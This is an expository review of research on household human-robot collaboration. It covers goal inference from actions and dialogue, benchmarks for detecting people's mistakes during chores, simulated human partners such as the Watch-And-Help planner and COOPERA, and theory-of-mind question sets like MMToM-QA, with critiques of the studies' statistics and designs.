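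GOOD learns only from dialogue. BALI, the system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), combines dialogue with observed actions. For example, a person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetch oats and fruit. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the request and the actions, such as fruit oatmeal or a parfait, and scores how well each matches. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and picks an action that is useful for the likely dishes.

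BALI can also ask a question, and it does so when

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C_q(t)\,\log n.$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's guesses, which is zero when the robot is certain and $\log n$ when all $n$ candidate dishes are equally likely. The rule therefore compares the robot's uncertainty, as a share of its maximum, with the penalty for interrupting, $C_q(t)$, which is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. With four candidates at probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 68% of its maximum, so the robot asks if the penalty is below 0.68.

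Ghose and colleagues tested this in 967 simulated cooking sessions. The simulated person made one of 30 recipes, averaging about 23 steps, and the robot didn't have the list. Systems that lacked BALI's combination of speech, actions and planning added 11 to 13 unnecessary steps per session. Without asking questions, BALI added 4.9, although its top guess was right only 57.5% of the time, about the same as GOOD's 56.7%. So most of the reduction came from choosing actions that fitted several possible dishes. With a larger language model and about two questions per session, BALI was right 78.9% of the time and added 3.1 steps.

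The reported timings are less convincing than the counts of unnecessary steps. When BALI could ask questions, its last wrong guess reportedly came 6–7% of the way through a session, which doesn't fit with more than a fifth of its guesses being wrong.

The same experiment gives a rough measure of how much harder the task is when the goal is left open. With the smaller language model, giving BALI the list of 30 recipes cut unnecessary steps from 4.1 to 1.6. Even in the open condition, the simulated person always chose from those 30, made no mistakes and never changed their mind. Ghose and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot arm, but with only three people from their own research group, who said their actions aloud so the robot didn't have to recognise them. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds per step.

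### Noticing when a chore goes wrong

A final-state goal also doesn't capture mistakes made along the way. Someone making instant coffee might add the powder, pour the water and forget to stir, and a cup on the table would still satisfy a placement goal. In *HelpMeOut*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether an AI system can detect such errors as they happen. They note that the human actions in earlier household benchmarks, including Watch-And-Help, are always correct by design, which makes them a poor model of people with dementia or a brain injury.

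HelpMeOut contains 20,000 episodes based on 50 everyday tasks, such as preparing food, doing laundry and taking medication. A planner produces a correct sequence of actions for each task, and in 12,000 episodes a second program inserts errors. There are nine types of error, including skipping part of the task, doing things in the wrong order, repeating an action and using the wrong tool.

The error program follows a psychological theory in which people skip things because a goal fades from mind and do the wrong thing because they fail to suppress a competing action. Each part $k$ of a task gets an activation level,

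$$u_k = \theta_{\text{goal}}(1-\theta_{\text{decay}})^k + \epsilon_k,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. If the level falls below a threshold, the simulated person skips that part. Otherwise there is some probability of another kind of error. Wang and colleagues set the values to match the error rates in two clinical studies. For the impaired profile, $\theta_{\text{goal}}$ is 0.48 and $\theta_{\text{decay}}$ is 0.20, so each successive part starts with 20% less activation than the one before, and the person is more likely to forget the later parts. The chance of another kind of error is 0.12.

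The system under test is given the name of the task and then the actions one at a time. At each step, it estimates the probability that an error has just appeared and lists the types of error so far. A skipped part counts as an error only when the person declares the task finished, because until then they could still go back and do it.

The results cover 500 test episodes, except for the human row, which covers 60. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a faulty episode above a correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC measures how well the monitor picks out the exact step, and guessing gives about 0.04. The "right step" column leaves out errors that only become visible at the end.

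| Monitor | Faulty or correct episode (AUROC) | Exact step (AUPRC) | First alarm on the right step | False alarms on correct episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.04 | 5% | 100% |
| Planner that knows the formal goal | 0.89 | 0.38 | 5% | 62% |
| Best trained network | 0.78 | 0.66 | 38% | 12% |
| Human annotators | 0.97 | 0.75 | 73% | 17% |

The planner's row is directly relevant to placement goals because this monitor works from the task's formal goal. When the person declares the task finished, the monitor checks for unmet conditions, which catches skipped parts with no false alarms. Before that point it does badly, raising an alarm in 62% of the correct episodes. It treats departures from its own plan as suspicious, but people often do a chore correctly by a longer route.

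The trained network detected errors of order and location fairly well but performed close to chance when the person used the wrong object or tool. Wang and colleagues also tested thirteen configurations of language models on the 60-episode subset. With reasoning switched on, the larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised their first alarm at the right step in 42–50% of the episodes with errors. They also raised alarms in 30–77% of the episodes without errors, which would annoy the people they were meant to help. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but the gap between these models and the human annotators is large.

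A program generated these errors, although two clinical experts who didn't know the labels judged most of them plausible. The correct episodes are also neater than real life, since the simulated person finishes one part of a task before starting the next. HelpMeOut doesn't test helping either. The monitor receives the name of the task, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from scratch, and it can raise an alarm but can't physically help, for example by fetching a spoon. A benchmark that combined HelpMeOut with Watch-And-Help would need a main agent that sometimes makes mistakes and a helper that can tell a mistake from an unexpected goal.

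## Building the simulated human

The main agent in Watch-And-Help is a planner that has an exact goal, never skips a step or changes its goal, and never makes the kinds of mistakes that HelpMeOut inserts. Every helper's speedup depends on how efficiently this planner works alone. Suppose a main agent that searches badly needs 100 steps alone and 60 with a helper, a speedup of 0.67. A main agent that knows the kitchen might need 50 steps alone and 40 with the same helper, a speedup of 0.25.

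Puig and colleagues wrote a planner to control the simulated human. They did not train a network to imitate recorded people, as earlier work had done for the cooking game Overcooked, because they expected such a network to be unreliable on complex tasks in a home that the agent can only partly see.

### One step of the planner partner

Suppose the main agent is in the kitchen and its goal is to get two plates and a wine glass onto the dinner table. It first looks around and sees plates 12 and 52 on the far counter, but it doesn't see wine glass 7.

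Next it updates its belief. Looking around the kitchen rules out the open surfaces there. This might leave a closed kitchen cupboard, the fridge and a living room cabinet, all equally likely because the belief started out uniform.

The agent then draws one layout of the home from this belief. Suppose the draw puts the glass in the kitchen cupboard. The agent redraws an object's location only when it sees something that contradicts it. If it drew a new location at every step, it might set off for the cupboard, turn towards the living room after a metre and then turn back.

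With a full layout, the planner can list its subgoals: plate 12 on table 31, plate 52 on table 31 and glass 7 on table 31. Any plates would satisfy the goal, but each subgoal specifies a particular object for the next stage to pick up.

The planner now has to choose an order. Three subgoals have only six possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so the planner samples orders with *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of checking them all. The search tries a first subgoal, simulates the rest of the task up to a step limit, and records how well it went. It does this many times and keeps an average result for each choice. In the standard version of the algorithm, the next simulation goes to the option $i$ with the highest value of

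$$\bar{x}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

$\bar{x}_i$ is the average result of option $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, $n$ is the total number of simulations, and $c$ is the exploration coefficient. The first term favours options that have done well, and the second favours options that the search has rarely tried. If the cupboard is right beside the agent, simulations that begin with the glass will tend to finish sooner, so the search will probably choose the glass as the first subgoal.

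A second algorithm, *regression planning*, turns this subgoal into actions. It starts from the desired result and works backwards until it reaches an action the agent can take immediately.

| Condition to bring about | Action that achieves it | What that action requires |
|---|---|---|
| Glass 7 is on table 31 | Put the glass on the table | The agent holds the glass and is at the table |
| The agent holds the glass | Grab the glass | The agent is at the cupboard and the door is open |
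| The door is open | Open the cupboard | The agent is at the cupboard |
| The agent is at the cupboard | Walk to the cupboard | Nothing more, so the search stops |

The agent takes the first step towards the cupboard and then repeats the cycle. Replanning takes 0.05 seconds on average, or about 12 seconds over a 250-step episode. If the agent opens the cupboard and finds no glass, it draws a new location for the glass only.

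Puig and colleagues describe the result as bounded rationality, because the plans are reasonably efficient but not optimal. A builder can adjust how good the plans are by changing the number of simulations, their maximum length or the exploration coefficient.

The uniform starting belief probably affects helpers' scores more than any of these settings. The main agent initially considers a wine glass as likely to be in the fridge as in a cupboard, so it searches without knowing where things are usually kept. A helper that opens doors therefore saves it more time than it would save a person at home. Watch-And-Help's appendix charts where each class of object starts in the helping homes, and those frequencies could be used as the starting belief of a more knowledgeable main agent.

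### How closely the planner resembles people

Puig and colleagues first compared the planner with people working alone. Six people did 30 of the test tasks, six tasks from each activity, with the same partial view and the same actions as the planner. Two people did each task, and the researchers averaged their step counts. People were slightly faster than the planner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11).

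They then recruited eight more people to watch 15 replays each, some showing a person's run and some the planner's. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the character behaved like a human with the same goal, judging its actions and ignoring its body movements. The planner averaged 3.38 and people averaged 3.72, which again was not a significant difference (p = .19).

Neither result establishes that the planner and people behave alike. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.25 on the gap of 0.34, so the data are compatible with the planner scoring anywhere from 0.2 higher than people to 0.85 lower. If the true gap were half a point, a study of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. The raters also gave real people only 3.72 out of 5, which suggests the replays look a little artificial whoever controls the character.

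Six people are too few to show how much people differ. The statistical test treats the 30 tasks as its sample, so the result is better evidence about other tasks of this kind than about other people. The six also worked under the same conditions as the planner, using a menu in an unfamiliar apartment with the exact goal in front of them, so the result doesn't cover people going about casually in their own homes.

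Small studies like these can still reveal bizarre planner behavior, though the fault found here was milder, with the planner occasionally searching the rooms in an odd order. Raters commented that people didn't look for objects in unlikely places or go back and forth between rooms so often. Puig and colleagues attribute the odd search order to the planner's bounded rationality and random sampling, and its uniform belief probably contributes too.

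### Real people in the main agent's place

A planner playing the human could behave unlike a person and still rank helpers correctly, which matters more for a benchmark. To test this, Puig and colleagues had 12 people play the main agent in 90 trials, using the same 30 tasks and three helpers. One helper was a planner pursuing the goal it had inferred from the demonstration. Another used a learned policy to choose subgoals and a planner to carry them out. The third planned as competently as the first but towards a random goal, the same one it had when it helped the simulated human.

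Each person did seven or eight trials and worked with each helper at least twice. After every trial, they rated the helper's knowledge of the goal, its helpfulness and their trust in it, each from 1 to 7.

The helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the planner, and the ratings agreed with the objective scores. Puig and colleagues also compared the cumulative reward, a score that combines success and speed, when each helper worked with people and with the planner. There was no significant difference for the planning helper (p = .1) or the learned-policy helper (p = .62). The helper with the random goal did significantly better with people (p = .03), because people finished more tasks within the time limit.

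In one trial, the main agent had to put a wine glass on the dinner table, but the helper was trying to put it in the dishwasher. When the planner played the main agent, the two kept moving the glass back and forth. A person playing the main agent noticed the conflict and put everything else on the table before coming back for the glass. An episode ends as soon as every predicate is true, so the helper had no chance to take the glass away again.

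The planner probably gets stuck because it plans afresh from the current state of the home and can't predict that the helper will move the glass again. Using it to simulate a person therefore overstates how often a helper with the wrong goal makes a task fail. But the human result makes such a helper look better than it should. In a real home, the helper would still be there after the glass reached the table, and having to work around it would annoy a person in a way that step counts don't measure.

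The ranking result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one of the three helpers had a random goal and almost any sensible partner would have ranked it last. The study doesn't show that the planner can correctly order two good helpers with similar speedups. All three helpers also earned higher rewards with people than with the planner, and the difference for the planning helper was close to significant, so a larger study might find that the planner understates good helpers too.

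Puig and colleagues recommend training helpers with the planner, then testing them with the planner on many tasks and with people on a smaller set. This is sensible because the planner takes few resources to run, and the tests with people exposed a fault in the planner that tests with the planner alone could not.

### The planner partners in NOPA and GOMA

The main agent in Online Watch-And-Help is the same planner, but it can see the whole home. It no longer has to search for anything, which makes it more like a resident who remembers where everything is. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark for MindZero, so some results from 2026 still depend on this planner.

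The helper in Puig and colleagues' NOPA uses the same planner that controls the main agent to predict what that agent would do under each candidate goal over the next 15 steps. If the main agent's next action isn't in the predicted plan, the helper discards that goal. The shared planner makes this test of goal inference about as favourable as it can be. A real person who stopped to answer the door could cause the helper to discard the correct goal. NOPA still outperformed the other helpers in a small test with 10 people, so its advantage doesn't come only from the shared planner.

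*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) keeps the planner and adds a simple script so that the main agent can talk. The script asks for help with a random part of the goal and answers the helper's questions. This simulated person takes in every message, even useless ones, whereas some of the 12 real participants stopped paying attention to a helper that talked too much.

### Simulated people with traits and routines

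All of these planners need someone else to give them a goal. In *COOPERA*, a language model also supplies the goals, and it simulates one person over several days.

Each simulated person starts from a short written profile and a conversation with another character. The model expands these into a description of the person's job, hobbies, habits and values. It also estimates scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), partly by answering a 50-item personality test as that person.

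The day runs from 9 am to 9 pm in one-hour blocks. At the start of each block, the model proposes an intention, such as cleaning the living room, that fits the profile, the time and what the person has already done. It then breaks the intention into three or five tasks that use objects in the home. To keep the prompt short, the software retrieves only the three most relevant past intentions and five past tasks, giving more weight to recent ones. The model checks the tasks twice, once against the profile and the day's history and once against the objects available, before the character acts them out. The history resets each morning so that the days vary. In the evening, the model judges whether each of the robot's attempts to help was useful and explains why, so that the robot can learn from the feedback.

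*COOPERA* provides evidence that these simulated people are distinct. A classifier trained to tell ten of them apart was 99.5% accurate when given their intentions and 83% accurate when given their tasks. In two studies with 25 participants each, participants matched profiles to behaviour with 76.4% and 71.2% accuracy. The first study used questions with three options, so guessing would have given about 33%.

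A simulated person can be recognisable without being realistic. A character who acts out its profile every hour is easy to identify, but a real extrovert might spend a whole day on a tax return. The simulated people's personality scores also varied slightly more than those of real populations, with a standard deviation of 0.94 against a typical 0.7 to 0.9. The robot's estimates of those scores from behaviour correlated with the true scores at only 0.34.

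A comparison with six real people is more informative. They described their personalities and recorded their intentions for five days, and the language model generated intentions for the same period from those descriptions. The generated days scored 0.81 against the real ones on a measure of similarity in meaning. Days generated without a profile scored 0.55, and those generated from another person's profile scored 0.52. This is good evidence that the profile helps the model predict what someone does. But the measure compares whole texts after removing the times of day, so it provides little evidence of whether the model gets the order and timing right.

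The study then tested whether the robot does as well with real people as with simulated ones. The table gives its success rate on the final day as an F1 score, which penalises both missed tasks and unwanted help.

| Who plays the person | Same person, same home | Same person, different homes | Different people, same home | Different people, different homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
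| Six people's recorded routines | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Six people taking part live | 0.488 | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.349 |

The scores with real people are all within 0.022 of those with the language model. However, the people in the second row are only partly real, because a language model broke the recorded intentions into tasks. Those in the third row chose objects and movements from lists and typed their answers in a short session. They said they mostly recalled their usual weekly routines, which made them more predictable than people living through a whole day. Both tests therefore leave out some of the behaviour that would be hardest for a robot to anticipate.

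The robot may also benefit from being similar to its partner, since both ran on Llama models. When the researchers gave the robot a model from outside the Llama family, its success rate fell in all four settings. The largest drop, from 0.439 to 0.362, was in the setting with different people in the same home. The replacement model was also smaller, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from the change of family.

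*PACT* (2026) builds on *COOPERA*'s simulated people to study when a robot should ask for information during several days of shared housework.

### Partners that answer questions

Other recent partners use a language model mainly for conversation. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash plays a user whose every reply must guide the robot towards the goal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the language model is given a character's food preferences and other wishes for the task. Its prompt instructs it to answer questions about them, correct the robot's mistakes and stay consistent, but not to reveal where objects are.

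These partners resemble the human in a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, who acts partly to teach the robot. A helper that does well with a tireless teacher may do badly with someone who answers "whatever's easiest" or doesn't answer at all. Neither prompt includes instructions to behave that way.

*LUDIUS* (2026) gives the language model less freedom. After the robot speaks or acts, the model selects which resident responds, if any, and which candidate reaction applies. In one episode, when the robot tells a resident called Lily that her drink is wine, her predefined reaction is to ask for water. If the robot hands her the cup without saying so, she takes it silently. If it puts the cup away and offers fruit instead, the model writes its own protest for her. Predefined reactions make episodes easier to compare, but they cover only responses that the designers thought of.

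Giving a language model different personalities does not replace recruiting different people. *InterSocialBench* (2026) compares people's judgments of how a companion robot should behave with those of seven language models under 16 personality conditions. It describes those conditions as a controlled collection of model responses, "not a random sample of human personalities". The same caution applies to *COOPERA*'s ten characters.

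### What a helper can learn wrongly from one partner

Watch-And-Help changes the apartments and goals between training and testing, but the same planner controls the main agent in both. A helper can therefore overfit to that planner without lowering its test score.

*Habitat 3.0* (2023), a simulator for robots and human figures in the home, includes a task with two objects to move. A helper trained with a single partner learned to fetch one particular object and leave the other. With a new partner, it did very well if that partner went for the other object and badly if they both went for the same one. Its average success with some partners was close to 33% or 66%, because one or two of its three training runs happened to fit. Such an average looks like mediocre performance but combines successful and failed runs, so testers should report each training run separately.

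A helper trained only with Watch-And-Help's planner could pick up several bad habits. The planner closes a cupboard when it finds nothing useful there, so the helper might treat a closed door as a sign that the cupboard has been ruled out. The planner also adjusts within one step when the helper takes over part of the job, so the helper has no reason to avoid grabbing a plate that the main agent is about to pick up. A person in the same position might already be reaching for it. And because the planner never pauses without a reason, the helper might read a brief hesitation as a change of goal.

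Training with more varied partners seems to help robots adapt to new ones. Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, tested robots on chores such as setting a table and unpacking groceries. Their method pushes the training partners to behave in recognisably different ways. With new partners in unseen homes, it achieved 35% higher success and 32% higher efficiency than the methods they compared it with. The new partners were also robots, so the results show that the method improves adaptability, but not that the robots would suit people.

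Some evidence from human participants comes from the cooking game Overcooked. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with a range of imperfect partners before playing with 40 people. These agents coordinated better than the alternatives, with fewer collisions, and participants rated the teamwork as more fluent. Each game lasted only 60 seconds, so the results may not carry over to an afternoon of housework.

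Builders of a household test could get some of the same benefit with little effort by varying the planner. Some versions could start with mostly accurate information about where things are, leave doors open, pause now and then, or give up on an object after the helper has moved it twice. Builders could also keep a few versions out of training. If the helper's speedup falls sharply with those versions, that is a sign that it has learned the habits of one program.

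## Inferring the goal from one demonstration

In the Watch phase, the helper must work out the simulated human's goal from one demonstration. One approach is to train a neural network on thousands of demonstrations labelled with their goals. The other, inverse planning, is to find the goal that would make the observed actions most likely for someone who plans reasonably well.

### The trained predictor

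Suppose the demonstration shows the main agent putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. Puig and colleagues give their network this demonstration as a sequence of symbolic states, one per step. At each step, a Transformer (a network that relates every item in a set to all the others) turns each visible object into a list of 128 numbers, and the network averages these lists into one description of the scene.

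An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, then processes the scene descriptions in order. The model averages the LSTM's output over the whole demonstration and passes the result to the 30 classifiers that output the predicate counts. In this example, the correct counts are 2 for ON(plate, dinnertable), 1 for ON(wineglass, dinnertable) and 0 for the other 28 predicates.

Puig and colleagues score the output by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the predicted predicates that belong to the true goal, and recall is the share of the true goal that the network predicted. If the network predicts the two plates, the glass and an unwanted fork, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 1, counting each object separately.

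| What the network received | Activities in the goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the states | One | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The last state only | One | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The main agent's actions | One | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All the states | Two | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Nothing (chance) | One | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Given all the states in the demonstration, the network rarely misses part of the goal but adds things that don't belong in it. A helper that acts on such a prediction will fetch some unnecessary objects.

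The last state alone gives a score far above chance, so the final arrangement of the home reveals much of the goal. Adding the earlier states raises recall by 21 points and precision by 6. One likely reason is that only the earlier states show whether, for example, the main agent carried a fork to the table or it was there all along.

The most informative row is the one where the predictor received actions and scored nearly perfectly. An action such as "put plate 12 on table 31" names the object and its destination, and the planner is unlikely to place objects that its goal doesn't mention. A short program that counts these placements would probably do almost as well as the network. The hard part of the Watch phase is therefore working out what the main agent did, and the goal is fairly easy to infer from that. A robot would have to recognise the actions from video, so a tester should always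 report whether the predictor received action labels.

Precision falls by 17 points and recall by 32 on goals that mix two activities. Puig and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. The network may have learned, for example, that someone who loads a dishwasher doesn't also put away groceries.

Scores per predicate also overstate how well the network recovers whole goals. If errors were independent, a network with a recall of 0.96 would find every part of a five-object goal 82% of the time, and one with a recall of 0.64 only 11% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the true figures will differ. Testers should report the share of goals that the predictor gets exactly right.

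### Inverse planning on the same demonstration

Inverse planning starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability $P(g)$ for each. It then applies Bayes' rule to the states $s$ and actions $a$ observed so far:

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, g).$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that someone with goal $g$ would take action $a$ in state $s$. After multiplying, the observer rescales the results so they add up to 1.

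Suppose the observer considers only two goals, setting the table and loading the dishwasher, with a prior of 0.5 each. The main agent grabs a plate. Both goals need plates, so this action has a likelihood of 0.4 under either. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for each goal, so after normalizing, the probabilities stay at 0.5.

Next the main agent walks towards the dinner table, which has a likelihood of 0.7 if it is setting the table and 0.1 if it is loading the dishwasher. The products are now 0.35 and 0.05 (leaving out the 0.4, which cancels), so the probability of table-setting rises to 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. A second step with the same likelihoods would raise it to 0.98. If the second step were towards the dishwasher instead, with the likelihoods reversed, the probability would fall back to 0.5.

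Only the ratio between the likelihoods matters. A common way to calculate them is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}.$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of an action for goal $g$, which is higher when the action leads to the goal sooner. $\beta$ controls how reliably the person chooses the best action. Suppose there are two choices and the wrong one takes six extra steps. With $\beta = 0.1$ per step, the person makes the right choice 65% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$, 95% of the time. The observer has to choose $\beta$, and a high value makes it draw confident conclusions from a single step.

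The model needs some noise, because if it assumed perfect planning, walking to the table would have zero likelihood under the dishwasher goal. If someone walked over to collect a dirty fork, the model would rule out the correct goal, and no later evidence could restore it.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses this action model with a prior that favours goals the agent can reach with little effort. The paper acknowledges that the model covers occasional, unsystematic departures from the best plan but not other forms of approximate rationality. If someone always forgets which cupboard holds the glasses, for example, the model will treat this systematic mistake as a series of unlikely accidents.

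### When the person plans badly

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the imperfection into the planning itself. Their model agent searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on the number of states it may explore, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The limit varies randomly and, with the settings in their main experiments, averages about 38 states. The search is also noisy, so the agent sometimes explores a less promising route.

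The observer runs this model in reverse with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As new observations arrive, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them and lowers the weight of the others. It extends a plan only when the observations go beyond the plan or diverge from it, which saves a lot of computation. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies them and drops the weakest. It can also propose new goals close to the agent's current position, so a goal it dropped too early can return.

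This lets the observer recognise a goal that the agent never reaches. In one test, an agent moves through a maze where coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it should have collected two other keys first. Methods that assume the goal is always achievable can't explain this move well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model allows for an agent that wants the blue gem but doesn't plan far enough ahead, so the algorithm correctly infers that the goal is the blue gem.

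In a pilot study with eight people and ten such episodes, the algorithm's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.89. The comparison method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann model, correlated at 0.51. It kept a high probability on the wrong gem after the agent had turned back, because its model of noisy actions makes undoing a previous move fairly likely.

The comparison method must first work out good actions for every goal, which can take a very long time. For each method, the table gives the share of episodes in which it ranked the true goal first three-quarters of the way through the episode, and its average computing time per step.

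| Test | Goals | Plan search: correct | Inverse RL: correct | Plan search: seconds | Inverse RL: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Cyberattacks on servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The inverse reinforcement learning method did no better than guessing in the maze and on the cyberattacks because its calculation didn't converge. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the full episodes in advance so that it could concentrate on the relevant states, its accuracy rose to 80%, 96% and 100% on the last three tests. An observer couldn't see a full episode in advance during a real task, but the result suggests that much of the new method's advantage comes from needing less computation.

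They also tested the algorithm on agents that didn't match its assumptions. With five real people, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze episodes and 73% of the block episodes, compared with 73% and 87% for agents that planned exactly as it assumed. The worst result in the block test was 43%, for agents that judged their distance from the goal much more crudely than the algorithm assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute some of these drops to nearly random behaviour, which would make the goal harder for any observer to infer.

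### Choosing between the two methods

Puig and colleagues tested only the network in the Watch phase, so a comparison for Watch-And-Help rests partly on argument.

The network needs thousands of labelled examples, which the benchmark supplies. Inverse planning can work without them, but it needs a model of how actions change the home and a planner that can pursue each candidate goal. VirtualHome provides both, but someone would have to build the model and planner for a real kitchen.

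Inverse planning should work better for goals that mix activities, because it can score any goal on its list, including groceries plus dishwashing, provided the prior doesn't rule it out. But the list can become very long. Choosing four different predicates gives 70 possible goals from the eight in the meal set, and 27,405 from all thirty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues never used more than 20 goals and name the fixed, finite list as a limitation. A later approach, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), uses features of the scene to suggest goals and applies inverse planning only to those. For instance, if someone spelling a word with lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "n", the method proposes "pink".

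A long list of goals also makes inverse planning slow. Running the main agent's own planner once per step for each of the 661 goals in Online Watch-And-Help would take about 55 minutes for a 100-step demonstration on one processor, at 0.05 seconds per run. The network needs only one pass. That delay may be acceptable between watching and helping, but it is too long for a helper that has to infer the goal while the main agent is working.

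Both methods depend on assumptions about how the main agent plans. In inverse planning these assumptions are explicit, so a tester can lower $\beta$ or swap the planner and see whether the inferred goal changes. The network learns its assumptions from one planner's demonstrations, so changing them requires training it on demonstrations from a different planner. As with NOPA, inverse planning's results look better than they otherwise would when it shares a planner with the simulated human.

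Action labels and a simple count of placements are probably enough to build a working helper in Watch-And-Help itself. Inverse planning becomes more useful when the demonstration is incomplete or goes wrong, because the count then gives only part of the goal.

### Asking language models about a person's goal

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns household inference into 600 questions that a language model can answer, half about goals and half about beliefs. The questions are based on 134 videos, made in VirtualHome-Social, of a person looking for an object. Each video shows 36 actions on average. For each question, a model receives part of a video and a written description of the home and the person's actions, then chooses between two answers.

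These questions test inference about a person's beliefs, which Watch-And-Help scores only indirectly. In a typical one, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. If she has been trying to get a water glass, does she think there is one inside? The better answer is yes, even though she is wrong, because otherwise she would have little reason to open it. *UserHarness* (2026) describes such questions as "a consistency check between belief, goal, and action".

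People correctly answered 93% of a sample of 120 questions. GPT-4V, given both the video and the text, scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its errors were systematic. It got 13% right when the person held a false belief, as Elizabeth does. When the person opened a container and closed it again without taking anything, it correctly answered only 4% of the questions about the goal. Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed the person wanted something inside, when closing the door was evidence that they did not.

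Their own method, BIP-ALM, combines inverse planning with a language model. It first converts the video and text into symbols such as In(apple, fridge). It then infers the goal $g$ and the belief $b$ together:

$$P(g, b_t \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(b_0)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi(a_\tau \mid g, b_\tau)\,P(b_\tau \mid b_{\tau-1}, s_\tau).$$

This extends the earlier formula to someone who can't see the whole home. The likelihood of an action now depends on what the person believes, and the last term updates the belief as the person looks around. A planner would be slow, so a language model supplies $\pi$. The method gives the model the state, the goal and the belief, and uses the probability it assigns to the observed action. Opening the microwave was 1.82 times as likely if Elizabeth believed there was a glass inside.

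With LLaMA 2, a much smaller model than GPT-4V, BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly after additional training on the benchmark's 1,000 synthetic household videos, and 59.7% without it. Replacing the planner with a small language model therefore brings back some of the need for training data.

Jin and colleagues also recorded three people searching for objects in two new apartments. BIP-ALM scored 77.0% on 120 questions about these recordings, almost the same as its score on the planner's behaviour. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one planner's habits, although three people are too few to show much of how human searches vary.

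### More recent methods and models

Later methods rely more on the language model and less on hand-written structure. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) criticises BIP-ALM for needing hand-designed symbols and extra training, and extends inverse planning to scenes with several people. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model decides which mental states matter for the question, proposes values for them and estimates the likelihoods. The model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misjudges the likelihoods of similar ones, and the method needs several model calls per question. ThoughtTracing also has a language model propose hypotheses about a person's mental state and revise them as the person acts.

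Zhang and colleagues' MindZero paper compares these two methods with language models working alone. The comparison uses all 600 MMToM-QA questions but converts the videos to text first, so it doesn't test vision. MindZero trains a small model, without goal labels, to propose mental states that explain the observed actions.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
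|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.0% | 67.2% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 34.8% |
| ThoughtTracing | 68.0% | 72.3% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 43.5% |
| *AutoToM* | 76.5% | 80.2% | 67.5% | 54.7% | 51.0% |
| MindZero | – | – | – | 72.7% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.2 rose to 73.5% when it reasoned before answering, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.8%, below the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Every model did better with inverse planning than alone, and the five models in the AutoToM row gained 11 to 16 points. Reasoning alone nearly closed that gap for GPT-5.2, so some of the benefit of inverse planning may come from more computation per question.

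The small-model results are harder to interpret. When a small model gave AutoToM an answer in the wrong format, Zhang and colleagues treated both options as equally likely, which pulls AutoToM's score towards 50%. They also built MindZero's training examples from MMToM-QA's own training videos, in the same two-option format as the test, while the other models had no such preparation. MindZero's 77.8% is impressive for a model of this size, but it doesn't show that the model would do as well on other kinds of household questions.

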